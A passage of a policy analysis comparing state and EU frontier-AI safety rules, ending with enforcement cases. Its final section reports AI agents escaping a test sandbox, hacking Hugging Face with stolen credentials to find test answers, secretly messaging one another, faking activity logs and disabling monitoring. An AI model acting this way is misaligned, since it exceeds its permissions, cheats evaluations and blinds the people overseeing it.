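The duty may still be hard to carry out because the AI auditing industry is small. CSIS adds that Illinois places obligations on the auditors themselves, who are often independent researchers, and fears that possible penalties will discourage them from auditing.

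### A template and its pull on other states

CSIS compared nine frameworks in 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Under all nine, developers must adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them. The nine differ much more on which companies, models and harms they cover. For instance, the EU code includes large-scale manipulation, which none of the state bills cover.

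The state bills also became more alike. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had settled on a version that companies could accept, bills elsewhere moved quickly toward it. The New York rewrite is strong evidence for this, since the governor used California's wording. But President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws that same week, and a governor who expected a fight with the federal government also had reason to choose a text that another large state had already adopted.

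Two more bills were pending when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. Massachusetts S. 2630 follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds and no mandatory audit. Michigan H.B. 4668 differs more from SB 53. It requires outside audits and applies to developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing over the past year, but it lets them decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS said the Michigan bill was not close to final approval and thought legislators might soften its audit requirement, though the Illinois example shows that they don't have to.

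### What joint evolution means for the ratchet

CSIS attributes the agreement among the nine frameworks to the fact that many of the same experts, companies and campaign groups took part in one process after another between the autumn of 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the report commissioned by California's governor and vice-chaired another of the code's working groups. State legislators coordinated their bills, and some of the campaign groups had the same funders.

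If this account is right, the overlap between the pledges and the laws is poor evidence that one caused the other, and three similar state laws do not count as three separate confirmations of the ratchet. The finding in New York's statute that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the use of frameworks repeats California's almost word for word, which is evidence that New York copied California. The sponsors' statements from the summer of 2025 are better evidence of the pledges' influence, because they came before SB 53 was law.

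Some provisions, however, have traceable origins. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The 72-hour deadline resembles existing rules for reporting data breaches and cyberattacks. The safety framework began as a document that companies wrote for themselves, and legislators in California and New York cited that practice when they made it compulsory. The pledges therefore probably helped determine what the laws require of companies' safety plans, but they explain much less about why states legislated or where New York's new office and the Illinois audit came from.

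### Applying the four tests

Both laws match the Seoul promise to publish a framework and the White House promise to report on new models. New York's June bill came closer to the harder Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Bores described the bill's ban as covering models that companies' "own tests" showed to be dangerous, which is close to what the companies had agreed to. The bill's wording was broader and would have let the state argue that a risk was unreasonable whatever the company's tests showed. Illinois has gone beyond the pledges by requiring outside audits of companies' compliance, which the companies never promised to allow.

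There is good evidence that voluntary commitments led to New York's original bill, because its sponsors cited the companies' promises and failures. The evidence is weaker for the final texts in New York and Illinois, which drew most directly on another state's law.

New York enforces its law through a permanent office and higher fines for repeat violations, while Illinois uses auditors. The audits restore part of the inspection that Ayres and Braithwaite thought necessary when companies write their own rules, although the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither state lets an official reject a weak framework. None of these powers has yet been tested in a real case, since the New York law does not take effect until January 2027.

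For the same reason, it is too soon to say whether either law will last. New York's June bill would have applied 90 days after becoming law, but the amendments have already delayed it to 2027. If one of the three states repealed its law, a large developer would still have to meet similar requirements in the other two. Congress, however, could displace all three laws with a single act.

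## The European Union: a binding law filled in by a voluntary code

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois took a document that companies already published and made it compulsory. The EU instead began with a law that set broad duties for developers of the most capable models, then had independent experts write a voluntary code on how to fulfil those duties. This approach is called co-regulation, and the EU also uses it to address disinformation.

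The Seoul commitments came too late to influence the AI Act, but they could still influence the code. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared and settled them in December 2023. National governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul commitments became public.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. CSIS confirms that negotiators for the member states were reluctant from the start to impose obligations on these companies. The three governments' proposal would have led to a code instead of a law, but it failed, and the Act contains binding duties as well as a code.

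### Four duties and a threshold

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". This means a risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely, for instance by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* (2024) gives the developers of these models four duties:

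- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity

The Act presumes that a model's capabilities are advanced enough if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The machine that would need three years to reach California's threshold would reach this one in about four months. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more between the two. The Act also has no revenue test, so low sales don't exempt a developer from the duties.

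A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, as the law firm Steptoe explains. It can exempt a model above the threshold too. The power to designate largely addresses Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models, provided the Commission notices such a model in time.

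### Writing the code

The four duties give developers very little day-to-day guidance. According to CSIS, legislators left the details to a code because the technology was immature and experts could revise a code more easily than a statute.

Drafting began in October 2024 under independent chairs selected by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation and 354 responses to the first draft. The final version was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, less than a month before the duties took effect.

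The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic risk. Its full text, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out a process that a signatory promises to follow:

1. The company writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must be "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice.
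2. It sets risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also describes the safeguards that each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that reaches a new one.
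3. It evaluates the model. Testers have to be at least as good at drawing out dangerous capabilities as the people likely to misuse it, and they may need a version without safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.
4. Qualified outsiders evaluate the model as well, with two exceptions.
5. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. It proceeds only if they are. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model.
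6. By the day of release, it sends the AI Office a model report that justifies the decision. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
7. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

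The code also makes the promise to protect model weights somewhat more specific. A signatory must defend them against insiders and against an outside team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. This minimum does not include defending against government spies. A theft of weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so the company must report it within five days even if nobody gets hurt, unlike in California and New York.

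### How the code limits a company's discretion

Under SB 53, a company can lower its standards as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Signatories of the code have less freedom to do this. They must keep a log of how and why their frameworks have changed, which addresses a complaint by Stelling and colleagues that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakening of commitments. At least once a year, they must also assess whether their frameworks are adequate and list any times they failed to follow them.

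Under California's law, the company described earlier could delete its framework's requirement for stricter safeguards on a model that could help novices build a biological weapon, and then release the model. If it had signed the code, it would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable without those safeguards, and attach the test results suggesting that it wasn't. The AI Office doesn't approve frameworks in advance, but it can conclude that a company with a weak one has failed its duty to mitigate systemic risk. No official has that power under the three state laws. As in Seoul, though, each company chooses its own tiers.

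The code requires companies to publish less than they promised in Seoul, where they agreed to publish their frameworks. It requires only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The first draft would have required signatories to publish both frameworks and model reports, with redactions.

The code's rule on late reports also favors informing the regulator. A signatory acting in good faith can send the full model report up to 15 business days late if it first provides an interim version. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the release, one day longer than this extension allows. But the deadline applies to the AI Office's copy, so the public might have waited just as long even under the code.

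### The dispute over outside evaluators

The Act requires evaluation without specifying who should do it. According to CSIS, it treats outside evaluation as valuable but optional. The first draft of the code called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, and the final version still requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different way of causing the harm in question. The earlier model must have either gone through the full process or gone on the market before the code was published. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing product might qualify, but a new flagship usually won't, since companies release flagships because they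 outperform earlier models.

The other exception applies when a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but finds no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is practical because the auditing industry is small, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could advertise terms that few evaluators would accept.

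Industry groups objected even to this version. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that some called the external assessments "burdensome" and also complained about the copyright and transparency provisions. They argued that the code went beyond the Act. According to CSIS, Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The industry groups have a point, because a developer can satisfy the wording of Article 55 with internal tests. But signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that evaluates its models well in some other way can still comply with the Act. The groups' objection is stronger as a prediction about how the Act will work in practice. Once the regulator has accepted one detailed way to comply, it will probably judge every other way against it, and a measure that legislators left optional may become hard to avoid.

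### What a signature changes

The four duties bind every developer of a covered model, whether or not it signs the code. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it has fulfilled them. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the Commission, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance in other ways.

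Under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies, for companies that follow harmonised standards. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* nevertheless claims that the code's signatories gain this presumption. The drafters described the code as a possible bridge until harmonised standards exist.

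A company that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard can design its own methods, but it has to demonstrate that they are "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission then assesses them.

At the start of August 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. It had called the other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach.

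Nine of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments have signed the code, counting xAI. None of the Chinese companies in that group has signed. Mistral, which never published the framework it promised in Seoul, has agreed to give one to the AI Office if the company develops a model with systemic risk. Europeans might never see that framework, because the code doesn't require Mistral to publish it in full.

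Meta is the most important company that did not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures going far beyond the Act. Meta had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, and it refused only when a similar promise acquired legal consequences. This suggests that signatures on a pledge are a poor guide to how many companies will accept a rule. It doesn't prove that Meta's earlier promises were insincere, since the code is also much more detailed.

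### Where the code came from

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contains the clearest link to the pledges. Its conclusion lists the Seoul commitments among the international approaches the drafters relied on. The Act required the drafters to take such approaches into account, so European law gave a voluntary pledge a formal way to influence the rules.

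Some of the wording also matches. The first draft's exception for sensitive commercial information was copied word for word from the Seoul text preserved by AGORA. Under the draft, companies were also to define a level of risk that would be "intolerable" without safeguards, the same term and test as in Seoul. Such specific overlaps are hard to explain by shared concern about AI alone.

Company practice influenced the drafts too. The first and second drafts both contained "if-then" requirements like those in the companies' frameworks. In the second draft, the chairs added "industry best practice" to the list of influences in their opening statement.

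The final chapter keeps the core of the Seoul procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous. It also keeps a version of the promise to explain how governments and other outsiders influence decisions about a model. However, it doesn't name the Seoul commitments and refers only to "international approaches".

In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' published frameworks with the code's safety and security measures. According to CSIS, they found a great deal of alignment. This supports the feasibility step of the ratchet, because the code's drafters could ask for many things that at least some companies had already described in their frameworks.

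A company's framework can align with the code on paper without being as strict. Both can have a section on thresholds, for example, even if only the code requires the thresholds to be measurable. In its December 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute reported that companies' practices fell below the code's standard. The reviewers named independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards as basic requirements that companies still failed to meet.

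The drafters called the Act itself their most important source. Besides the pledges and frameworks, they also drew on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and hundreds of submissions. Bengio had publicly praised the Seoul commitments before he helped write the code. According to CSIS, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Act's negotiators a benchmark for their compute threshold. A common cause behind the pledges and the law explains much of why Europe regulated these models at all, and the pledges help explain the procedure it chose.

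### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

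The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate's (2026) guide to the Act. The fine is for breaching the Act, since the code has no penalties of its own, but the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

These limits change the earlier calculation about a company that gains $50 million by launching a model without its promised safeguards. If its annual revenue is $20 billion, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of that, or $600 million, compared with $2 million in California for breaking its framework and lying about it. The risk of even a fraction of the maximum could deter the launch. But for a company with revenue just above $500 million, the limit is about €15 million, and the early launch would still be profitable. The threat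 of a recall would matter more to that company, because it could lose the sales as well.

The rules took effect while the EU was loosening other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the law and delay its rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, incorporates the package. METR's summary of the law, updated on 28 July, still lists the duties to assess, mitigate and report, with enforcement from 2 August. The amendments therefore appear to have left the main duties for the most capable models intact.

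*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, argues that the code's success will depend on political will and on whether institutions have the capacity to enforce it. The AI Office has to judge technical claims by companies that know their own models far better than it does. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to help them apply the code consistently. The taskforce could help the office learn what works, but it also gives companies a regular opportunity to argue for lenient readings.

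### How the European rules fare on the four tests

The EU rules match the pledges more closely than any American state law does. The code includes the hardest Seoul promise, not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, and a signatory can't remove it by rewriting its framework. The match is looser for a company that doesn't sign, because Article 55 requires it to mitigate systemic risks without expressly requiring it to withhold a model.

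The Seoul commitments can't have produced the law's duties, because negotiators had settled those five months earlier. The commitments did influence the code, as its first draft acknowledges.

On paper, the Act has the strongest enforcement provisions of these laws. A permanent regulator can see unredacted documents, impose fines that grow with a company's size, and take a model off the market. How much these powers constrain developers depends on how willing the Commission is to use them against companies that are mostly American.

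The main duties appear to have survived a revision that weakened other parts of the Act, an early sign that they may last. But the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. The code is easier to change than the Act, and harmonised standards may eventually replace the code. A signatory that left the code would still have to comply with Article 55.

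## Which promises became duties and which were dropped

The EU's rules require developers to do most of what companies promised in 2023 and 2024. The three American state laws cover many of the same subjects, but they mostly require a company to describe what it does.

A duty to act obliges a company to do something, such as test a model or restrict access to its weights, while a duty to disclose only obliges it to report its practice, however modest. For example, California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks, so a developer that never uses them can comply by saying so.

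### Ten promises compared

In the table, "to act" and "to disclose" mean promises in the two pledge columns and legal duties in the state columns. The last column labels duties in the EU's AI Act "statute" and commitments that only signatories of the code accept "code". The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

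| Item | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Absent | To disclose | To disclose, and follow it | To disclose, and follow it | To disclose, and follow it, from 2028 | To disclose, mainly to the regulator, and follow it (code) |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | To act | To act | To disclose | To disclose | To disclose | To act (statute) |
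| Use outside testers | To act | To act | To disclose | To disclose | To disclose | To act, with exceptions (code) |
| Protect model weights | To act | To act | To disclose | To disclose | To disclose | To act (statute) |
| Share information with governments and other companies | To disclose | To disclose | To disclose, to authorities only | To disclose, to authorities only | To disclose, to authorities only | To disclose, to authorities only (statute) |
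| Report publicly on models | To disclose | To disclose | To disclose | To disclose | To disclose | To disclose, mainly to the regulator (code) |
| Mark AI-made content | To act | To act | Absent (separate law, SB 942) | Absent | Absent | To act (statute) |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Absent | To act | To disclose | To disclose | To disclose | To act (code) |
| Withhold a model that crosses them | Absent | To act | To disclose how it decides | To disclose how it decides | To disclose how it decides | To act (code) |
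| Research societal risks | To act | To act | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, but signatories must assess some of these risks (code) |

The Seoul text in AGORA's archive covers all ten items. All three states turned its three promises to disclose (publishing a framework, sharing information and reporting on models) into duties. Of its seven promises to act, the state laws turned five into duties to describe what the company does and dropped the other two, content marking and research on societal risks. The EU kept six of the seven as obligations to act, three in the statute and three in the code.

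Only part of the promise to share information became a legal duty. Companies pledged to share information with each other and with governments, but the state laws require them to report only to public authorities.

The range of harms covered also shrank. The White House commitments included testing for bias and discrimination and working to protect privacy and children. The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that discriminated against millions of job applicants would fall outside that definition. CSIS points out that the EU code also covers threats to fundamental rights. The three state laws also leave out two White House promises that aren't in the table: rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses and building AI to help with major social problems.

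### When a description becomes binding

In all three states, a large developer must comply with its own framework, so a more specific promise creates a stricter duty. Suppose one company writes that only 40 named employees can access its model weights, while a competitor writes that it uses "appropriate access controls". If an attorney general learns that 200 people at each company have access, the first company has plainly broken its framework, but the competitor probably hasn't.

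Testing is close to compulsory for a related reason. METR argues that developers must carry out the risk assessments their frameworks call for under the Illinois act, because the act requires them to publish the results. Each state's law also defines a framework as a document with protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a document with no method of assessment probably wouldn't qualify. But none of the laws specifies how many tests a company must run or how demanding they must be.

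### The promise to withhold a dangerous model

The companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Bills in California and New York would have banned releasing dangerous models, but neither state enacted such a ban. Instead, a company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. It could describe a meeting where executives read the test results, and then release the model regardless of those results.

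New York and Illinois each have one ban on deployment, which starts in January 2027. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed its disclosure statement there and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The ban does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

Anthropic showed in April 2026 that a company may hold back a model without such a law. Its Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, an ability as useful to criminals as to the people who repair software. According to CSIS, Anthropic gave access to a limited set of vetted organisations instead of releasing the model publicly. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments. But because Anthropic did deploy Mythos to selected users, its decision was closer to the milder Seoul promise to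 proceed with a model only if the remaining risk stays below the company's threshold.

CSIS adds that "no authority could have compelled that decision". California, for example, had no power under SB 53 to block a wider release. If Mythos was above the law's compute threshold, giving it to outside organisations so that they could secure their software probably counted as deployment, and Anthropic would have had to publish a report on the model's risks. But the attorney general could only have sued after a wider release, for up to $1 million per violation, if that release had broken Anthropic's own framework.

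SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also fits Mythos badly. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". If the model finds a vulnerability and a human hacker plans and directs the attack, the harm may fall outside the definition, even if it exceeds $1 billion.

Anthropic had signed the EU code by April, but the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August. A developer that released a similar model in the EU today without adequate safeguards could face a recall. The US government also restricted Mythos in June, though it used export controls, which are unrelated to the pledges.

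CSIS warns that another company might have released Mythos for commercial or strategic reasons. The case also doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if a competitor had been about to release an equally capable model. Some developers' frameworks now treat that situation as a reason not to pause.

### Marking AI-made content

Of the White House promises in the table, only content marking became a full duty to act in California, through a separate law. The pledge was unusually specific about marking. A mark should identify the service or model that produced an image or recording, but not necessarily the user. Companies would also build tools for checking whether a file came from their systems. The pledge didn't cover content that nobody would mistake for reality, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

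California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, has a similar design. Governor Newsom signed it on 19 September 2024, ten days before he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark identifying the company and the system in the images, video and audio their systems make. They must also offer users a visible label and a free tool that detects the company's marks. Like the pledge, the law doesn't cover text. A company that breaks it owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

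SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but legislators postponed it to 2 August 2026. In the same amendment they added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on the same day, 2 August 2026. It requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, and it requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes. The Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. New York may follow, since a 2026 budget bill published by the State Senate proposed requiring providers to attach data on the origin of synthetic content.

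These laws developed separately because they address deception, which doesn't require a frontier model. A small company's image generator can produce a convincing fake of a politician, so the number of users is a better test than training compute of who should be covered. California can therefore regulate image companies that are far too small to count as large frontier developers.

The legal duty clearly matches the promise, but whether the promise caused it is less clear. In 2021, two years before the White House pledge, the Commission had already proposed a duty to label deepfakes. California's requirements for hidden marks and detection tools resemble the pledge more closely, but the industry's technical standards for recording a file's origin use similar methods and could have influenced both.

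### Duties that neither pledge contained

Legislators also imposed duties that the companies had never promised to accept. The most important is whistleblower protection, which is in California's and Illinois's AI laws but not New York's. In California and Illinois, a large developer must run an internal channel through which safety staff can report dangers anonymously. It must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

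California also makes it easier for these employees to win a retaliation lawsuit. An employee who was dismissed, for example, has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

European law already protected whistleblowers in general, but the experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter thought it left gaps. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended that the AI Office create a dedicated channel for reports about AI. According to METR, the office now has an online tool for this.

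The states' other additions include fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, regular confidential reports on the risks of models used inside the company, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The text of the Illinois act sets the incident deadline at 72 hours, as METR reports, not the 15 days that CSIS gives.

The Illinois audit requirement goes further than any of these. Governor Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer may comply with the act by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

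Nearly all these additions help outsiders learn what a company is doing or punish it for misleading them. They make disclosure more reliable but don't restore the duties to act that the states left out.

### Why the demanding promises fell away

Industry opposition is the most obvious explanation for why some promises were dropped. CSIS thinks it probably helped defeat the bans on deployment, as did concern that such rules were too prescriptive and burdensome. State bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions as they advanced and end up with narrower disclosure duties. The audit requirements in California and New York fit this explanation, since legislators removed them in the face of opposition.

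But industry opposition doesn't explain well how the states treat model weights. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to guard them, so a duty to do so should have been one of the easiest to accept. Yet all three states only require companies to describe their security. Opposition also doesn't always succeed, since the EU kept outside evaluation in its code despite industry objections.

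Another possibility is that legislators couldn't write a standard that a court could apply. The White House text called model evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry", and Wang and colleagues found that the commitments offered no clear way to decide whether a company had done enough. A judge can readily establish whether a company published a framework or whether an image contains a hidden mark, but would find it much harder to decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable, especially before anyone has been hurt. This helps explain why content marking became a duty to act and withholding a model did not.

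The EU's experience complicates this argument. Its AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, which is no more precise than many of the promises the states declined to enforce. But the EU has a regulator that can interpret the word and a code that spells out in detail what it requires. California's SB 53 gives no agency the power to define adequate security, so the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a company's security was inadequate. The obstacle in California was therefore partly the lack of a regulator. New York's new office can make rules, so it could fill some of this gap, though its powers mainly concern disclosure.

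The reason California's legislators gave was that they wanted more evidence. The findings in SB 53 recommend a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and say that smaller developers may need further legislation later. A legislative analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. The findings also state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the act creates no general duty of care. This suggests that legislators deliberately chose to require information first, as the governor's working group had recommended.

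However, legislators adopted this approach only after Newsom had vetoed their stricter bill. They also gave up some of the best sources of evidence. Outside audits would have shown whether companies in California followed their frameworks. New York's original bill would have required companies to report some thefts of model weights even if no one had been hurt yet, but the final law does not. A legislature that mainly wanted to gather evidence would have had good reason to keep both requirements.

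Opposition therefore seems to best explain why the audits and bans were dropped, while the difficulty of writing a standard better explains why marking survived as a duty to act. The wish for evidence explains the reporting system that remained, and legislators' response to the reports will show how serious that wish was. California must produce annual summaries of safety incidents from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, while Illinois must produce its first by January 2029. If the summaries reveal serious failures, legislators who wanted evidence before acting will have it. But all three states will publish only anonymized, aggregated incident data, so the summaries won't show which company was responsible or whether it had broken its own framework.

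## Whether the new rules bind in practice

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California had announced no fines under the act. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, had published no figures on them, and its first annual summary is due in January 2027. The law can work without fines, since the attorney general has nothing to punish when companies follow their own frameworks. But OpenAI gave the state two reasons to consider using its new powers in 2026. In February it released a coding model that, according to a watchdog, lacked safeguards required by OpenAI's framework. In July it disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into another company's servers.

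### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

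OpenAI replied that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts.

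Even if OpenAI reads the clause correctly, it may have misjudged the model's long-range autonomy. The company acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the clause didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release.

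Calvin's point about timing matters most for the law. SB 53 allows a developer to publish a revised framework, but OpenAI instead explained its narrower reading in the report on the model in dispute. If a developer can settle every ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release, the duty to comply will constrain it very little. Companies do have to interpret their own documents, and OpenAI may have meant the clause this way from the start. The act's exception for good-faith statements doesn't solve OpenAI's problem, because it applies to the ban on misleading statements and not to the duty to follow the framework.

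Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no action on the complaint since. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

### An attack that nobody had to report

The second case began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the sequence:

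1. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their full ability.
2. It confined the models to a "sandbox", an isolated environment. Their only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.
3. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.
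4. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its servers, partly by using stolen credentials.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

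At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident, three clearly don't fit:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury | No known death or injury |
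| Loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No sign of damage near $1 billion or of mass casualties |
| Deception of the developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law excludes only tests designed to bring out the deception itself. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Investigators from METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which OpenAI had not asked them to do.

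The stronger argument against filing a report is that the deception may not have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, since the agents were trying to get test answers. But they had shown that they could escape, coordinate in secret and attack an outside company. A careful developer could reasonably have filed a report under the fourth heading, even if the state didn't think one was required. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local only that the act isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

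A later disclosure may fit the definition better. In October OpenAI said agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for tests wouldn't apply. The state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Incident reports are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed one.

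Over the summer, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. Mission Local reported that none of these incidents fell under SB 53 either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the act.

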